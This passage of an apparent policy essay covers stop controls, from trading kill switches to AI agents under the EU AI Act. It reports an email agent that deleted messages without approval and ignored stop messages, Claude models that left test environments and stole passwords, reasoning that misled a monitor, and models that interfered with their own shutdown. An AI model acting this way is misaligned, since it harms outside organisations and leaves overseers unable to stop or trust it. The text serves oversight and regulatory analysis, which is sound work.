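Neither control reverses a completed trade, because the shares belong to somebody else. Suppose a program has mistakenly sold 30,000 shares of a 50,000-share order when the trader uses the kill function. This cancels the sale of the other 20,000, but the trader still has to buy back the 30,000. If the price has risen by 40 cents a share by then, the mistake costs another €12,000 even though the program has stopped.

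| Control | How quickly it works | Effect on actions under way | Whether it depends on a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits and throttle | Before the order leaves | Prevents them | Only to restart |
| Alerts | Within five seconds | None | Yes, to respond |
| Kill function | "Immediately" once used | Cancels waiting orders, but trades stand | Usually |
| Shutdown plan | No figure | Firm arranges how to manage remaining orders and positions | Usually |

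Only the limits help against a program that trades faster than people can react, and only the shutdown plan deals with the positions a firm already holds. The plan must include "alternative arrangements" for managing them, but the regulation sets no deadline for closing unwanted positions. A deadline could make things worse, since a firm forced to sell $3.5 billion of shares by noon would push prices down and increase its own loss. Without one, however, a firm can halt all trading and still not be in a safe state, because it can keep losing money on the positions it holds.

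### A five-second pause for a whole market

Exchanges can also halt trading for everyone. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and largely recovered within minutes. Much of the selling was in the E-Mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 share index. According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, a fund manager's algorithm sold about 35,000 of these contracts between 2.32 and 2.45 p.m., when there were too few buyers to absorb them.

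At 2.45 and 28 seconds an automatic safeguard at the exchange, CME, paused trading in the contract for five seconds. The IFM (2011), an educational body for the futures industry, explains that traders could still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, but no trades went through. The pause was meant to prevent a chain reaction of stop-loss orders, which sell automatically once the price falls to a set level. It came exactly when the contract hit its low for the day, and prices then began to recover.

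CME Group (2010) attributed the rally to the pause, which it said let buyers return. The exchange was praising its own safeguard, and nobody can know what prices would have done without it, but the timing is consistent with its claim. Five seconds is too short for most people to work out what is happening, but long enough for other firms' computers to send new orders and for the market to match buyers with sellers again.

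The pause did not stop the selling algorithm, which kept selling until 2.51, by which time the market was rising. An exchange can protect the market from a program, but only the firm running it can shut it down.

In June 2010 the SEC approved a rule that, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010), required exchanges to stop trading in a stock for five minutes if its price had moved 10% in the preceding five. A stock that moved 10% gradually over Knight's 45 minutes would not have triggered a halt.

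Exchanges can also cancel completed trades, which no kill function can do. They cancelled some of the trades from 6 May and let many others stand. But a trader who bought shares in the panic and sold futures to balance the risk could then lose the shares and be left with the futures position. The regulators' report, quoted in Benzinga's *SEC report lessons learned from the flash crash*, warned that uncertainty about which trades will be cancelled can make firms less willing to trade. CME wanted uniform standards, set in advance, for cancelling trades.

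### When a halt does the damage

The flash crash also provides the best argument against quick stops. The regulators' report found that many firms have their own trading pauses, which react to market signals. If many firms pause while prices are falling, sellers are left without enough buyers. When CME's pause began, outstanding orders to buy SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500, had fallen to about 600,000 shares, a quarter of the morning's level.

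In a hypothetical market, five firms each offer to buy 1,000 shares, at €10.00, €9.90, €9.80, €9.70 and €9.60. A seller of 3,000 shares gets an average of €9.90. If the three firms with the highest offers use their kill functions, the same seller can sell only 2,000 shares, at an average of €9.65. Each of the three firms may have had a sensible reason to stop, but together they caused a small crash.

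A halt can also hurt the firm that uses it. Many strategies buy one asset and sell another at nearly the same time, so that a general rise or fall in prices has little effect on them. If someone stops the program between the two trades, the firm has made only one of them and is exposed to those price moves.

The EU regulation therefore requires that a firm be able to shut down its algorithm "without creating disorderly trading conditions", and it refers elsewhere to an "orderly withdrawal" from the market. These aims can conflict with a kill function that works immediately, because a firm that supplies a large share of the buy orders in a falling market may be unable to stop at once without causing disorder.

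The objection is serious for firms whose standing orders other traders rely on, but it hardly applies to a router that is trading by mistake. SMARS normally handled about 1% of American share trading and Knight as a whole about 10%, so disconnecting the router would have removed far less trading from the market than disconnecting the firm. The objection weakens as the stop gets narrower, which is a good reason to require firms to know which program sent each order.

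### What regulators have found since 2024

In May 2024 two British regulators fined Citigroup's London broker over a trading mistake. According to the Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2024), a trader wanted to sell $58 million of shares on 2 May 2022 but typed the amount into the wrong field and created a sale of $444 billion. Automatic controls blocked $255 billion of it. The other $189 billion went to an algorithm that spreads its selling over the day, and further controls suspended most of that. The algorithm had sold $1.4 billion when the trader cancelled the rest, 14 minutes after placing the order. An index of European shares fell just over 4% within five minutes, and the firm lost $48 million.

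The cancellation worked, but it came late. The trader had seen a single pop-up listing 711 warnings, with only the first 18 lines visible without scrolling, and had overridden every warning that could be overridden. The team that normally watched such orders had handed over to another desk eight minutes earlier, and that desk did not pass on 284 alerts about the sale. A separate monitoring team e-mailed about the sale 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled. While the algorithm was selling, the firm was checking newswires to find out why prices were falling.

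The FCA criticised the firm's limits, warnings and monitoring, but not its ability to cancel orders. The London desk had no hard limit on the total value of a sale, although the New York desk had had one since 2013. When the Covid pandemic made markets volatile, the firm also loosened a control that suspends live orders, and it never checked whether the control was still effective at the new setting. The FCA fined the firm £27.8 million, and the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks, fined it a further £33.9 million in its *Final Notice* (2024).

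Since then, the published reviews have concentrated on pre-trade controls. The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (August 2025) found these adequate at all ten trading firms it examined, but found weaknesses in some firms' testing and documentation. It reported nothing specific about kill functions.

The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates national regulators, went into more detail. After a flash crash in the Nordic markets in 2022, it examined with them in 2024 how firms apply pre-trade controls. The ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) reports that most firms had such controls, but that practices differed and were not always robust. Its guidance, which is not binding, addresses several of the failures at Knight and Citigroup:

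- Traders should not be able to override hard limits on their own.
- Firms should check the running total of child orders against the customer's original order, so that an algorithm cannot get stuck in a loop. This is the check that Power Peg lost in 2005.
- Real-time alerts may lead staff to use the kill function, and firms should consider retesting an algorithm when they change how its kill switch works.
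- A firm that uses an outside supplier's algorithm must be able to suspend it without the supplier's consent or help.

Neither review reports how long kill functions take to work in practice or how often firms use them. ESMA has also proposed new trading-halt rules for exchanges, in its *Final Report on SI notification, volume cap and circuit breakers* (2025).

### Trading algorithms and the AI Act

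AI systems that trade shares do not currently count as high-risk under the AI Act, although ESMA notes that the list of high-risk uses comes up for review every year. Eurofi's *AI Act key measures and implications for financial services* (2024) points out that existing trading and market abuse rules already partly mitigate the risks. An AI trading program needs a kill function under the 2017 regulation but therefore does not have to meet Article 14(4)(e).

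The two laws also place the main duty on different companies. The trading rules bind the financial institution that uses the algorithm, whereas the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems bind the provider (Oxford Law Blogs, 2025). A trading firm is in breach if it cannot stop a program it bought. If an employer cannot stop its applicant-ranking software, the first question is whether the software company built in a stop.

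The AI Act does not specifically require a throttle or a five-second alert for a high-risk system that acts as fast as a trading program. Article 14(4)(e) would serve as the kill function, and the ability to override or reverse outputs would have to cover actions the system had already taken. As with the hypothetical grid controller, any requirement for safeguards that work without a person would have to come from Article 9, because Article 15 leaves them optional.

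A provider could still borrow the idea of a throttle. Suppose the invented benefits agency normally refuses 15% of applications, and a fault raises this to 25%. Its system makes 10,000 decisions an hour, or 200 every 72 seconds. It counts the refusals in each batch of 200 and halts if there are more than 45. A normal batch has about 30 refusals and a faulty one about 50, so the system would probably halt after one or two faulty batches, instead of running for 20 minutes until an official noticed. It would also halt by chance about once every ten hours of normal operation, and someone would have to check the batch and restart it.

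## AI agents that keep acting: stop controls in 2026

A trading firm can cancel its waiting orders because they pass through its own systems, but an AI agent often leaves work in systems that its user does not control. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes agents as AI systems that pursue complex goals on their own, with little human oversight.

An agent usually consists of a language model and an ordinary program that calls the model repeatedly. The program sends the model the user's instructions and a record of what has happened so far. The model writes the next action, such as deleting an email. The program carries out the action, adds the result to the record and calls the model again, until the model's output marks the task as finished or something ends the program.

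Typing "stop" only adds a line to the text the model reads, and the agent stops only if the model responds by ending the task. Shutting down the program that calls the model stops the agent whatever the model would have written next. Experiments in which models interfered with their own shutdown, including one that Gardhouse and colleagues describe, are another reason not to rely on the model's cooperation.

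### What a complete stop has to cover

Suppose a company asks an agent to organise a trade fair for 3,000 guests. The agent runs on the company's server and has the passwords for the company's mail and purchasing accounts. It has booked a hall, started five helper agents on rented computers to send the invitations, and scheduled a daily reminder through an outside mailing service. An employee then notices that the invitations give the wrong date and shuts down the main agent.

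Each of the five helpers sends an invitation every five seconds, so together they send 60 a minute and will continue until every guest has the wrong date. If the employee also cancels the mail password, which takes her 30 seconds, only 30 more invitations go out. The mailing service has its own copy of the guest list, so the wrong reminder still goes out the next morning.

| Part of the task | What stops it | Can anyone undo it? |
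|---|---|---|
| The model's next step | Ending the program that calls the model | Nothing has happened yet |
| A tool in use, such as a payment | Cancelling the operation or letting it finish | Sometimes, through a refund |
| Helper agents | Ending each one, which requires a list of them | Depends on what each has done |
| Scheduled jobs | Deleting them from the service that runs them | Future runs, but not past ones |
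| Access rights | Cancelling passwords and keys | The access, but not the copying of information |
| Messages already sent | Nothing | No, though a correction can follow |

If the employee ends the helpers while the main agent is still running, the main agent may start new ones. Cancelling passwords is the most reliable step because it also works against helpers that nobody has listed. But the agent then can't clean up after itself, so a person with separate access has to cancel the hall booking.

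### The agent that went on deleting email

Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence laboratory, works on making AI systems do what people intend. On 23 February 2026 she posted that an agent had been deleting her email and that she could not stop it from her phone. According to Fortune (2026), the post made her the most talked-about person at Meta for a day.

The agent was OpenClaw, a program that people can run on their own computers. Yue ran her copy on a small desktop machine and sent it messages from her phone. According to TechBriefly (2026), she had asked it to suggest emails to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". It had worked well for weeks on a small test inbox. Then she connected it to her much larger real inbox, and it began deleting emails.

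Yue blamed a process called compaction (AI Incident Database, *Incident 1542*, 2026). A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so when the record of a task grows too long, the program replaces the older parts with a summary. If the summary omits the instruction to wait for approval, the model chooses its next step without it. This explanation is plausible, but it is Yue's own diagnosis.

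Slashdot's *Meta AI Security Researcher Said an OpenClaw Agent Ran Amok* describes how the researcher sent the agent repeated stop messages from her phone, but the deletions continued. She then ran to the computer. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* quotes her message telling the agent that it had not stopped until she "killed all the processes on the host".

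It is unclear why the messages failed. The program may have held them back until the current series of actions was over, or the model may have received them and continued anyway. The extent of the damage is also unclear. TechBriefly reports more than 200 deleted emails and OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) reports hundreds, while the AI Incident Database records only an attempt to delete. All these accounts are based on Yue's posts and screenshots.

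Yue had a working stop control, but it was in another room, so her stopping time included several failed messages and a run to the computer. A button on her phone that ended the program would have been much faster. Deleted email is one of the easier things to restore, since many mail services keep it in a bin for some weeks. The same delay would have been worse with an agent that was sending emails.

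The approval rule had the same weakness as the stop messages, because it existed only as text for the model to read. If Yue had given the agent a password that allowed it to read email but not delete it, the mail service would have blocked every deletion, whatever the summary left out. The agent later wrote an apology with a promise that it would not happen again, but another compaction could remove that promise too.

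### Four intrusions that nobody stopped at the time

The AI company Anthropic disclosed four incidents between July and September 2026 in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. All four happened during security tests in which a model had to find a piece of text hidden on a practice machine. The model was told that it had no internet access, but the test environment, built by the outside firm Irregular, was connected by mistake.

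According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began checking its records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic halted all its security tests that day, found three incidents the next day, and notified Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July. The two organisations it reached had not noticed the incidents. The earliest dated from April, so it had gone unnoticed for at least twelve weeks.

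Anthropic's first search missed the fourth incident, which happened in January and became known in August. Anthropic's later assessment describes how each incident ended.

| Model | What ended the activity | When Anthropic noticed | What the model had taken or changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | The target stopped responding | 24 July | User data and passwords copied, a user account deleted |
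| Claude Mythos 5 | The session timed out | 24 July | Harmful software run on 15 outside systems, a security company's passwords copied and used |
| Internal research model | The model broke off after identifying a real company | 24 July | Files copied, a remote-control script installed |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | The run used up its allowance of text | August | Passwords copied, settings changed, one person's data read |

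No person ended any of the runs, although each involved 10 to 34 hours of active work. Anthropic monitored some risky tests in real time, but for most it reviewed only a sample of the records afterwards. A stop button would not have helped, because nobody knew there was a reason to use it.

The public registry where Mythos 5 had placed the harmful software responded fastest, removing it automatically after about an hour. By then 15 systems had run it. Anthropic believes all of them belonged to security firms that deliberately install new software to inspect it.

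Ending a run also left the damage in place. A stolen password works until its owner changes it, and the owners did not know they had to. When the internal research model stopped, its remote-control script was still on someone else's machine, so stopping alone did not produce a safe state. Anthropic said it was working with the organisations it had reached to repair the damage, and by September it had notified all of them.

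### Why the models did not stop themselves

The internal research model broke off unprompted, but that offers limited reassurance. When Anthropic replayed the run from the point where the model had identified a real company, the model broke off within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays.

In another experiment directly relevant to stop messages, Anthropic replayed the Mythos 5 run from points just before harmful actions and inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The table shows how often the model then stopped, by the number of steps it took between the reminder and the action.

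| Steps after the reminder | Replays that stopped |
|---|---|
| None | 90% |
| One | 55% |
| Two | 45% |
| Three | 40% |
| No reminder given | 0% |

The reminder was not an order to stop, and the results come from replays of one unusual run by a model that did worse than Anthropic's others in later tests. Still, they show that an instruction can lose much of its effect within three steps, even without compaction. An overseer who sees the model obey a typed message once cannot assume that it will keep obeying.

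The early version of Opus 4.6, by contrast, tried to stop. It had accidentally made its practice machine unreachable, so the task was impossible, and it issued an abort command, which failed because of a fault in the test software. The model tried to abort seven more times during the run, and between attempts it looked for other targets.

Anthropic then replayed the incident in which the internal research model's target had shut down partway through. This time it gave the model a command for ending impossible tasks and promised no penalty for using it. In every replay, the model gave up within four steps of losing its target. A working command like this might therefore have ended two of the four incidents before they affected any outsider. Article 14(4)(e) does not require a system to have such a command, since it concerns only the people who oversee the system.

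Anthropic has since added an automatic stop. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes software that watches for attempts to leave a test environment, blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Ending the task is important because an agent that is only blocked may try again. A filter in one of Anthropic's coding products blocks single actions and lets the agent continue, at least until three blocks in a row prompt a question to the user. Anthropic estimated that this filter would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions, but in a few replays the model often responded by trying something similar.

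An agent's written reasoning can also mislead monitors. One monitor that reviews records after the event flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's reasoning kept describing its surroundings as simulated. When Anthropic showed the monitor only the actions and their results, it flagged about half. An overseer who relies on an agent's own explanations could make the same mistake.

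Almost everything known about these incidents comes from Anthropic. In July it called them closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models. It revised that account in September, finding that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence to suit their task. It still considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, is investigating.

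### Which products document a stop control

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) examined what the developers of 30 prominent agents say about them in public. It found that:

- Twenty document a way to pause or stop the agent.
- Four document none, even though they carry out tasks autonomously. They are Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot's Breeze, IBM's watsonx and n8n.
- Five give users little or no chance to intervene between sending a request and the end of the task.
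- Twelve offer no monitoring of usage, or only a notice once the user has reached a limit.

Some business platforms only let users stop every agent at once or withdraw an agent from use altogether, which discourages people from using the stop. If one of a company's forty agents is sending customers wrong invoices, the employee who notices has to weigh the harm from those invoices against interrupting the other 39 agents, which slows the decision.

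The figures are based on documentation, so an agent on the list of four may have a stop control that its maker never mentions. A documented control may also fail, as the abort command did in Anthropic's test. The index did not measure how quickly the controls work or whether they also stop helper agents and scheduled jobs, and these things matter more to a user than whether a button exists.

### When the AI Act applies to an agent

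Most agents are AI systems under the Act, but only high-risk ones fall under the stop clause. An agent that tidies someone's inbox is not high-risk, but the same software is if its provider intends it to rank job applicants.

Many agents have no single purpose, so a provider might try to avoid the duty by not stating one. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 treat general-purpose systems as high-risk unless the provider explicitly excludes high-risk uses in all its materials. An exclusion in the terms of service is not enough if the other materials suggest that such uses are feasible and foreseeable. For example, a company could not advertise its agent to recruitment departments and exclude recruitment only in the terms of service.

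The 2026 amendments also deal with customers who change an agent's purpose. If an employer adapts a general office agent to rank applicants, the employer becomes the provider and must supply the stop control. The original company must help, for example by providing technical documents and information on known failures, unless it clearly ruled out adapting the system this way. In that case, the employer could be responsible for stopping software it did not write and cannot inspect.

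Agents that are not high-risk have far lighter duties. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) notes that the transparency rules still apply to them, so an agent may have to tell people that it is an AI even if it has no stop control.

The model inside an agent is subject to separate rules for general-purpose models, which the European Commission has been able to enforce since 2 August 2026. Providers of the most advanced models must address risks of large-scale harm, including loss of control (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). The rules do not explicitly require human oversight (*Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?*, 2026). A voluntary code of practice fills in the details, and Gardhouse and colleagues found that it lists loss of control among the risks to assess but does not discuss emergency stops.

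### The Commission's inquiries

The July disclosures came just before the Commission gained its new powers. By early September it had sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies worldwide, according to MLex (2026). On 9 October its scientific panel held a special meeting on models escaping control.

Euronews reported on 14 October that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic (*EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the Commission's AI Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests (Constantin, *'AI must remain under human direction'*, 2026). The requests covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used. A lawyer told The Next Web that a company can be fined just for refusing such a request or giving misleading answers.

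*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings could begin in December or January. The proceedings could lead to fines of up to 3% of yearly sales. The Commission has confirmed only that it is assessing the companies' replies.

The Act does not apply to research, testing and development of models before they reach the market. Some lawyers conclude that it does not cover the incidents, because they happened during tests. They can also argue that the companies never intended a model to affect outsiders, and that extending the Act to laboratory work could discourage the tests that reveal dangerous abilities.

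The opposing argument is that the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI, told MLex that the Act cannot leave a "regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent starts operating in the real world. The Commission has separately suggested that a company's internal use of a model might already count as placing it on the market. It plans to decide case by case, which Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, considers too uncertain.

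The exemption fits poorly when a test deletes a real customer's account, whatever the company intended. But "real-world testing" ordinarily means a planned trial, so to apply the Act to such a case, the Commission would have to stretch the usual meaning of either that phrase or "placing on the market". Lagodinsky seems right that the Act needs an update if courts read the exemption broadly, because the risk arises as soon as a capable model can reach other people's systems, which can be months before its release.

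### Does the Act need separate rules for agents?

One view is that the existing duties suffice if providers design oversight for the whole task. An agent has not come to a halt "in a safe state" in any useful sense while its helpers are still sending invitations. A provider who took that phrase and the Act's risk duties seriously would already keep a list of helpers and scheduled jobs and have a quick way to cancel passwords.

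*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) supports this reading. It proposes judging each action in light of what the agent has already done, and treats a person's power to approve or reject a proposed action as the oversight intended by the Act. It also warns that sending every action to a reviewer would satisfy the letter of Article 14 but defeat its purpose. One of the Opus 4.7 runs had about 2,070 actions, so reviewing each for 30 seconds would have taken more than 17 hours. Requiring approval only before irreversible actions would take far less time, but the provider must know in advance which actions those are.

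Gardhouse and colleagues are much more sceptical. An automatic kill switch works only if someone has anticipated the event that should trigger it, which is hard when agents face unfamiliar situations. Going back to an earlier state is impossible after an irreversible action. They argue that Article 14 assumes both that overseers can follow what an agent does in real time and that stopping or reversing it is technically feasible. They also doubt that deployers are clearly obliged to put in place the oversight measures that providers specify.

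Those criticisms support a case for explicit rules. These could require an agent's passwords to expire after a short time unless a person renews them. Like a landmine's self-deactivation mechanism, this would work without anyone present. In the trade fair example, a mail password valid for ten minutes would have capped the wrong invitations at 600 even if nobody had noticed the error. The rules could also require a delay before irreversible actions and a record of every action, kept after the agent is gone, to show what needs undoing.

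Explicit rules have limits too. No provider can undo a change in someone else's system without the owner's help. Passwords that expire would not have helped in the Anthropic incidents, because the passwords belonged to the victims. An agent that loses access halfway through moving a company's files may leave them in two places, so a fixed expiry time could cause harm even when a task is going well.

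For high-risk agents, the existing text can be largely sufficient if the forthcoming standards specify that a halt includes helpers, scheduled jobs and access rights. Providers of other agents have no stop duty. Neither Yue's inbox nor Anthropic's security tests were high-risk uses, so Article 14 would not have applied to them however it was worded. A stop rule covering such cases would have to be part of the duties for general-purpose models or a new duty for all agents, whatever their use.
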